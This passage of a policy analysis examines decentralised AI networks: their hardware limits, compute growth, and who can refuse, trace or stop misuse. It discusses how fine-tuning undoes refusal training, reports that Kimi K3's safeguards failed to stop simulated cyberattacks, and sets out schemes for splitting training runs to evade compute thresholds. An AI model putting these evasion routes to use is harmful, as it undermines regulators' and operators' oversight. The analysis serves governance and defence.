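Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Covenant-72B came out in March 2026, after the duties for new models had taken effect, so it does not get the extra time the Act gives older models.

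These powers work best against a company with customers or assets in Europe. An order to stop distributing Covenant-72B would not affect existing copies. The Act also does not compensate victims. In 2025 the Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability law, so someone who lost money to a phishing email would still have to find a defendant and sue under national law.

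## How far the networks are from data centres in scale and capability

Covenant-72B is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but a network can serve models it did not train. It can serve the best open-weight model that its machines can hold and run at an acceptable speed. The computing its participants contribute limits what it can train.

### The best open model of late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index designed to put models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

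Other measures give different gaps. Since January 2026, open models have been an average of four months behind the frontier in Epoch AI's index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall in a ranking based on over 17,500 sessions with real users. Even so, any network that could run K3.1 Pro would be offering a model only months behind the frontier.

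### Which networks could run it

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and the K3.1 Pro model card describe the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion, so it should need similar hardware. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's files at 1,561 GB, compared with the 1,400 GB expected at four bits per weight. Holding the files would take at least 66 graphics cards with 24 GB each, rather than the 59 needed for 1,400 GB.

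The table shows how long one user would wait for 10,000 tokens. The hosted service runs K3.1 Pro, and the other rows are for K3. The first row comes from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement by the developers of vLLM, a program for running large models. The last row uses the same calculation as for Petals, with 60 milliseconds per trip and no reading time.

| Machines | Tokens per second | 10,000 tokens |
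|---|---|---|
| 16 Nvidia GB300 chips | 118, or 370 with speculative decoding | 85 or 27 seconds |
| Moonshot's hosted service | 77 | 2 minutes |
| Four Mac Studios in one room | 14.7 | 11 minutes |
| One home machine, heavily compressed weights | 4 | 42 minutes |
| 66 cards in separate homes | 0.25 | 11 hours |

A network like Public AI is the best placed to run K3, because one partner could supply a whole server. vLLM reports that K3 barely fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Public AI planned to launch with three groups of eight A100 cards, but no single group could have held the model, since each has at most 640 GB of memory. Serving many people takes more chips than the minimum. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, which would draw almost 45 kilowatts at full load, according to 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*.

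On AI Horde, only an owner with a server or a cluster of large Macs could offer the model. MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, describes a cluster of four Macs with 512 GB of memory each. The cluster took about four hours to build a web app that a cloud service built in 15 minutes. If the four Macs were in separate homes, network delay alone would add 40 minutes to a 10,000-token answer. Delay slows a cluster even within one room. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* gives a speed of 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 over one with much lower latency.

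Petals-style splitting could therefore hold K3.1 Pro but would be useless for conversation. It would suit work that can wait overnight, such as summarising an archive or writing practice problems for another model. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect has already used pipeline parallelism across scattered machines to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project.

A smaller model might suit volunteers better. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would fit on 23 cards at four bits each. It scored 323 on Raschka's chart, not far below K3.1 Pro.

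### Cheap idle cards and a cheaper hosted service

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Few private owners could match that price with hardware bought for the purpose. The Macs in MindStudio's example cost about $16,000 each, or $64,000 in total. Running day and night for one user, they would generate about 464 million tokens a year, which Moonshot would sell for $4,600. At that rate, they would take almost 14 years to produce text worth their purchase price, not counting electricity. Serving several users at once would shorten that time.

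Renting is no cheaper for light use. Hyperstack ran K3 on spare capacity for $64 an hour. At that price, the rented machines would have to produce almost 1,800 tokens per second to bring the cost down to $10 per million tokens, and only a busy service could sell that many.

Idle hardware changes the calculation because its owners have already paid for it. Chen and colleagues make this case for pooling gaming cards and powerful laptops, and add that a scattered network can survive a power cut at any one site. If the 66 home cards draw 350 watts each and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them all costs $1.85 an hour, and the pool would match Moonshot's price at 51 tokens per second. If each user received a token every four seconds, the pool would have to serve about 200 requests at once, which is plausible for batch work if the cards had enough memory left. At 24 cents per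 kilowatt-hour, a more realistic price in many homes, it would have to serve about 600 requests at once.

Data centres also do more computation per unit of electricity. At their rated speeds, an H100 can do about seven times as much arithmetic per watt as an RTX 3090, and older cards in a volunteer pool would be even less efficient.

The network would also need spare cards, because cards go offline. If each of the 66 cards is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all of them will be available together 51% of the time. Holding every layer on two cards would make the complete model available 99.3% of the time, but would take 132 cards.

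### Running a model at home instead

Folding@home founder Vijay Pande expects people to run AI models on their own devices instead of pooling those devices. Several experiments in 2026 support his view. Willison (2026) describes "streaming experts", a form of offloading that reads from disk only the experts needed for each token. One user ran Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, on a laptop with 96 GB of memory.

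Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, or 16 GB at four bits each. A laptop reading all of them from disk at 6 GB per second would take 2.7 seconds per token, though it can keep some of the experts in memory. A trillion-weight model spread over 21 homes would take about half as long per token, but it would need 21 graphics cards and expose the prompt to strangers. An iPhone has run a 397-billion-weight model by reading weights from storage, but at 0.6 tokens per second, which is too slow to be useful.

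A machine with more memory can run the model much faster. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* relays one user's report of running K3 on a machine with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 cards. That machine was 16 times as fast as the 66 separate homes would be. The user had compressed the weights to two or three bits each, which probably made the model's answers worse.

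Pande's prediction is most convincing for people who own good hardware and want privacy. A model that fits on their own machine gains nothing from being split over the internet, and a model that doesn't fit will be slow whether they split it or run it locally. The prediction is less convincing for people whose only device is a phone or an old laptop. AI Horde's many anonymous users, for example, contribute no computing.

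Networks also offer some independence from large providers, which may matter more to their members than speed. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, argues that alternatives can be worthwhile without matching the frontier, but finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. A network serving K3.1 Pro can keep running if Moonshot closes its own service, but it cannot offer a better model until a company with a data centre publishes one.

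### How much computing a training network could gather

To avoid this dependence, a network would have to train its own models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computing used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

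Bandwidth would probably not stop this growth soon. INTELLECT-1 sent 8 bits for every weight. Sending 4 bits for a quarter of the weights would cut the data to an eighth, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the run could use 8² = 64 times the computing. Exchanging data while the machines keep computing could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together, these methods would permit a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the losses of quality stayed small when developers combined them.

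The harder question is how many machines would join. Epoch AI looked for comparisons in two other networks. Folding@home's announced peak, sustained for 100 days, would give

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4. The lower peak that the project's own scientists calculated would give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training used only 30% of the machines' speed, as Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the total would fall to 2.6 × 10²⁴, about five times Covenant-72B.

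The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose network performs about 943 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Equipment for each 10¹⁸ calculations per second costs around $30 million, so equipment for the whole network would cost about $28 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with that much money could build a one-gigawatt data centre and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a model, so the comparison shows only how much equipment private owners will buy when a network pays them to run it.

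| Run or comparison | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days, with 30% usable | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Folding@home's announced peak for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest frontier runs as of 2025 | roughly 6 × 10²⁶ |
| A data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ |

### Growth since 2024

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and that the fast growth could last three to six years. Those estimates are inconsistent. At 20-fold a year, 50-fold growth would take 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth would take 2.8. It would take three to six years only at about fourfold a year, which is slower than the frontier's growth.

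The 2026 runs suggest growth closer to the slower rate. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which had finished 16 months earlier, a growth rate of just under fivefold a year. At 20-fold a year, a run in March 2026 would have reached about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Orion-100B stopped in June after less than 10²¹ FLOP. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change it. But if the computing used in frontier training runs has kept growing fivefold a year since Epoch AI's estimate, it is now about 6,000 times what Covenant-72B used.

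*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) argues that independent contributors are closing the gap faster than the United States or China, and that they are training "frontier-scale" models. Long-run growth rates gave the first claim some support, but growth since INTELLECT-1 does not support it. The models fall short of frontier scale by a factor of at least a thousand.

Incentives are a likely reason for the slowdown. Folding@home's surge of volunteers did not outlast the pandemic. Bitcoin pays its participants in coins they can sell, but people who train a model have little to sell once its weights are published. Owners of data-centre cards also have the easy alternative of renting them by the hour to a company like Macrocosmos. Epoch AI does not expect the networks to catch up with the frontier this decade.

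### Why home PCs do not out-compute a laboratory

The popular claim that the world's home computers have more computing power than a leading AI laboratory is plausible on paper. Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, one of the largest data centres in Epoch AI's analysis, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. In the 16-bit format common in training, an H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an RTX 3090 gaming card about 71 trillion. Matching the site would take about 4.2 million RTX 3090s, and people own far more gaming cards than that.

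Node-0 shows roughly how much of that speed a network can use. The 1,700 cards that took part did 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP of training in about 22 days, an average of 0.5 trillion operations per second each, which is less than 1% of an RTX 3090's rated speed. The H100s would also run below their rated speed, but at 30% of it each would still do almost 300 trillion operations per second. At Node-0's rate, matching New Carlisle would take about 180 million cards, compared with about a million devices on Folding@home at its peak.

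This comparison is harsh because many of Node-0's cards were online for only part of the run, and better software could raise the average considerably. But home computers normally take part only some of the time, which a count of all the cards people own doesn't reflect.

Estimates of professional networks' speed are also uncertain. Epoch AI credited Covenant AI's network with 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a frontier data centre. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have needed only six days of computing. The network's usable speed during that run was probably well below Epoch AI's figure, because the roughly 135 B200 chips whose work counted in an average round have a combined rated speed of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format.

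## Who can refuse, trace and stop misuse in each network

People can misuse a network that can run a capable model, even if each answer takes hours. The table compares five networks on the six powers of oversight. Plain text is drawn from the networks' papers, policies and documentation, and italics mark inferences from how each system works.

| Power | Petals | AI Horde | BeeNet | Covenant-72B | Public AI |
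|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | *Nobody reliably, as the client tries another worker* | Haidra's server, and volunteers for their own machines | *The operator's gateway* | *Nobody, as anyone can run the weights* | Metagov's gateway, with an Amazon filter |
| Detect misuse | Hosts of the first layers may recover the text | Filters for sexual content involving children | Workers can read prompts, *as can the operator* | A validator scored training work; *nobody monitors later use* | The filter and stored chats |
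| Trace misuse to a person | *No common record* | Network addresses and prompts, mostly from anonymous users | Receipts without the text, *plus the operator's accounts* | *No record of users* | Email addresses, network addresses and chats |
| Remove a participant | Clients drop failed workers; *nobody can ban a user* | Moderators | The operator admits workers *and could exclude customers* | The validator chose whose training work counted | Metagov |
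| Change or stop the model | *The owners of every copy of a layer, acting together* | Developers approve image models; *Haidra could close the server* | *The operator* | Covenant AI during training, nobody since the release | Metagov |
| Answer to outsiders | *Nobody for the public swarm* | Haidra, in Luxembourg | *The operator* | *Covenant AI* | Metagov, in the US, with capped liability |

AI Horde, BeeNet and Public AI each have a gateway, and its operator holds almost all the powers to refuse, trace and stop misuse. None of the five networks divides most of these powers among independent parties.

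### One request in three networks

Suppose someone wants 1,000 personalised emails that appear to come from a bank and ask customers to confirm their details.

Someone who wants to use Public AI to write 1,000 fake bank notices must first register with an email address. A filter may let the request through because a real bank might send a very similar notice. The number requested by one account is a better sign of misuse. Metagov can suspend the account, and its records link the chats to the email and network addresses, though the email address may be a throwaway.

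Suppose someone uses AI Horde to generate 1,000 phishing emails that name a bank. They don't need an account, and the prompt filter is not designed to detect phishing. Only the server handles all 1,000 jobs. If it spreads them over 100 workers, each worker's owner could see about ten emails and nothing about who requested them. A volunteer who has blocked the bank's name will not get the jobs that contain it, but other volunteers will.

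If a victim complains, Haidra can search whatever prompts and network addresses it has kept. For registered users, AI Horde also stores an ID number from the outside service they logged in with, so investigators could ask that service to identify them. But the account's owner may not have written the request, because since 2023 users have been able to create shared keys that let friends and family generate text under their account, as *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* explains.

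On Petals, the owner of the first worker in the chain could recover most of the text. The client can use a different chain for each session, so perhaps no owner handles more than a few of the emails. Petals also has no common record that could be searched afterwards, and no organisation to do the searching.

### Where a control can sit

| Place | Information available there | How people get around it |
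|---|---|---|
| Weights | The current conversation | Fine-tuning a copy |
| User's software | Everything the user types | Installing different software |
| Gateway | All requests, and patterns across an account | Opening new accounts or using another gateway |
| Worker | One job, or only activations | Trying another worker |
| Records | Whatever the network logged | Hiding the network address, or waiting until the records are gone |

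Controls in the user's software are the weakest, because both AI Horde and Petals accept requests from third-party programs. The gateway is the best place to detect a campaign of misuse. AI Power Grid, which runs a separate network on AI Horde's software, reserves the right to monitor users, block content, suspend accounts and report violations to the authorities. Once someone downloads the model, the gateway's controls no longer apply, and only controls in the weights remain.

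### Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in the last stages of training. These refusals can be unreliable even before anyone tampers with the model. Government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Refusal training also leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so fine-tuning can make it accessible again.

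Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

Fine-tuning on that scale is still cheap. For a model with 7 billion weights it would take

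6 × 7 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or about 12 hours on one H100 at 30% of its rated speed. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding good enough data may be the harder part for an attacker.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data, then regularly interrupted normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The method made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as models got larger. It is not yet known whether the result holds for a model thousands of times larger, or for skills instead of facts.

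Moonshot had less success removing hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released version kept 83% of the other version's improvement over K3.

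K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Finding software flaws also relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot's figures do not show how quickly fine-tuning could restore the lost 9.5 points. An attacker might not bother with fine-tuning, because they could instead use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

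### The open-weights objection

Many people doubt that a network's controls can achieve anything when it serves open models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights are public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Anyone a network refuses can run the same model elsewhere.
3. An abuser loses nothing by doing so.
4. The network's controls therefore achieve nothing.

The first premise is true of the models these five networks have served or trained. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

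The second premise depends on the size of the model and on what hardware the person owns. A gaming graphics card can run an 8-billion-parameter model, but many of AI Horde's anonymous users probably don't have a suitable machine. They could rent one for a dollar or two an hour, but a rental company would normally ask for an account and a payment card, which would make a fraudster easier to trace than an anonymous request would.

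Large-scale abuse is a good test of the third premise. A million phishing emails of 300 tokens each come to 300 million tokens. A single home graphics card running a small model on many requests at once, at 1,600 tokens per second, would finish in just over two days. The home machine that ran a compressed Kimi K3 produced four tokens per second, so it would take more than two years. Moonshot's hosted K3.1 Pro could write the emails for about $3,000, but Moonshot could close the account.

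The third premise therefore holds for small models and for criminal groups that can afford their own servers, but not for an individual who wants to use one of the best open models on a large scale. A volunteer network without limits could help that person a great deal. Even on AI Horde, which runs smaller models, a million emails would use several days of the whole network's text output, so its operator would have a good chance of noticing.

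AI Horde's filter also protects volunteers by keeping illegal images off their machines, even if every refused user generates them elsewhere. However, a network's controls cannot stop people from running a model outside the network once its weights are public.

### Several gateways and shared block lists

A network can use several gateways to avoid depending on one operator, but this makes refusals easier to evade. If each of five gateways independently catches 90% of harmful requests, someone who tries all five will be refused by all of them only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A shared filter would raise this to 90%, but all five gateways would then miss the same requests.

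The gateways could also share a list of banned users. A list of banned keys would achieve little in Lin and Zhang's market, because a new signing key is free. For a ban to work, the user has to lose something that takes time or money to replace, such as a deposit or a balance of earned credits.

Shared lists also spread mistakes, because one gateway's false accusation can shut someone out of all five. Each entry could name the gateway that made it, give a reason and expire after a set time. The other gateways could then treat an entry as a warning and decide for themselves, which is close to what the fediverse administrators wanted.

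### Auditors and appeals

Lin and Zhang's public log is append-only, so outsiders can detect if the operator deletes or rewrites an entry. Their market uses the log to guard against dishonest payments, but gateways could record bans and refusals the same way. Outside auditors could then check a random sample of these decisions, selected as in the market's audits.

In Lin and Zhang's design, an auditor can abstain when the evidence is unclear, and a worker can appeal to a human reviewer. Both rules reduce false accusations and would also suit user bans. It is hard, though, to give reviewers enough evidence without showing private prompts to more strangers.

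### Acting quickly or acting together

Requiring several signatures for a decision protects a network from one dishonest or hacked keyholder, but it slows the network's response in an emergency. Suppose each of five keyholders has an 80% chance of being reachable within the hour and a 2% chance of being corrupt or having had their key stolen, all independently.

| Signatures needed | Enough keyholders reachable | Enough corrupt or stolen keys |
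|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.008% |
| 5 | 33% | under one in a million |

The best number of keyholders to require for a decision depends on the harm a wrong decision could do. A wrongful pause interrupts service for some hours, while a malicious software update could harm every volunteer. A network could let any one keyholder pause the service for 48 hours, require three to extend the pause, and put permanent changes to a slower vote. A keyholder whose pauses the others keep rejecting could lose the power to pause. Bittensor's planned review period of one or two days would suit permanent changes but would be too slow for emergencies.

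The keyholders also have to be independent, unlike Bittensor's three, who all belong to one foundation. A pause works only at gateways whose operators have agreed to apply it. Some networks might have nothing to pause, as in the no-off problem Long describes.

### Privacy against tracing

Tracing misuse requires records, any of which could expose honest users. In Lin and Zhang's market, the operator may have deleted the prompts by the time a victim discovers a fraud, leaving only digests (short codes calculated from the text) in the log. The same text always gives the same code, so someone could guess a prompt and check it against the log. To prevent this, Lin and Zhang mix secret random data into the prompt's digest.

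They do not mention doing this for the answer's digest. If they don't, a victim who had the exact text of a phishing email could find the matching job in the public log, as long as the email was the model's whole answer and the fraudster had not changed it at all. But anyone could also use the log to check guesses about other people's answers.

A network could also split its records, so that the gateway stores who sent each job, an outside auditor stores the encrypted text, and the two sets of records share only a job number. Linking a person to a prompt would then require both organisations, perhaps after a court order, and neither could browse users' conversations alone. Investigations would be slower, and the split would not help if the person had used a false identity from the start.

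### Rules that count computing

Controls on users apply after somebody has trained a model. Some governments also regulate training itself, using the amount of computing as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. This works best when frontier training needs huge data centres, which are easy to find. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the need for such data centres.

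*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) makes the most detailed case for concern. In its scenario, a developer secretly spreads a training run over many small sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, above which one proposed international agreement would require registration. The sites have 100-megabit connections and can train for about two years. The last column of the table shows how much computing an efficient run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

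| Rule to evade | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed international ban, 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU systemic-risk threshold, 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Large runs lose more because averaging the work of many sites is inefficient and each site's limited memory forces the developer to train a smaller model for too long. The largest run would cost $3.8 billion, but its effective compute would be only about a fifth of California's threshold. Rahman based the efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 participants, so the estimate for thousands of sites is very uncertain.

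Kryś and colleagues describe a related trick, compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, as money launderers do with cash deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls reliance on visible clusters "increasingly fragile" and warns that it could fail within a decade.

The first argument against alarm is scale. Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI hardware equal to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. Rahman's largest scheme would need the equivalent of about 75,000, or 0.5% of the total, and a private company would struggle to buy that many in secret. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement in decentralised training themselves. They therefore think export controls on chips will remain useful.

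Rahman also sees some hope of detecting secret training runs spread across many sites. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, since a site could use less bandwidth than an average American home. But hundreds of sites need many staff, any of whom could report the scheme, so Rahman recommends rewarding whistleblowers. Rahman also recommends a chip registry and surprise inspections, and would require sites with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory to register. The registration rule would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half.

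Rahman's scheme is very different from a volunteer network because its developer is rich and secretive. Volunteer projects have to recruit in public, so regulators can find them easily. Covenant-72B's participants were paid but joined just as openly. Each needed a server with eight B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, and the proposed agreement would have required every one of those servers to be registered. It would not have required this of Node-0's home computers, but Node-0's whole run used too little computing to be monitored under the agreement.

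A network with no operator is easier to find than to stop. Epoch AI concedes that decentralised projects limit which models regulation can reach, at least where enforcement depends on large data centres. In 2026 the affected models are around the size of Covenant-72B, still far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
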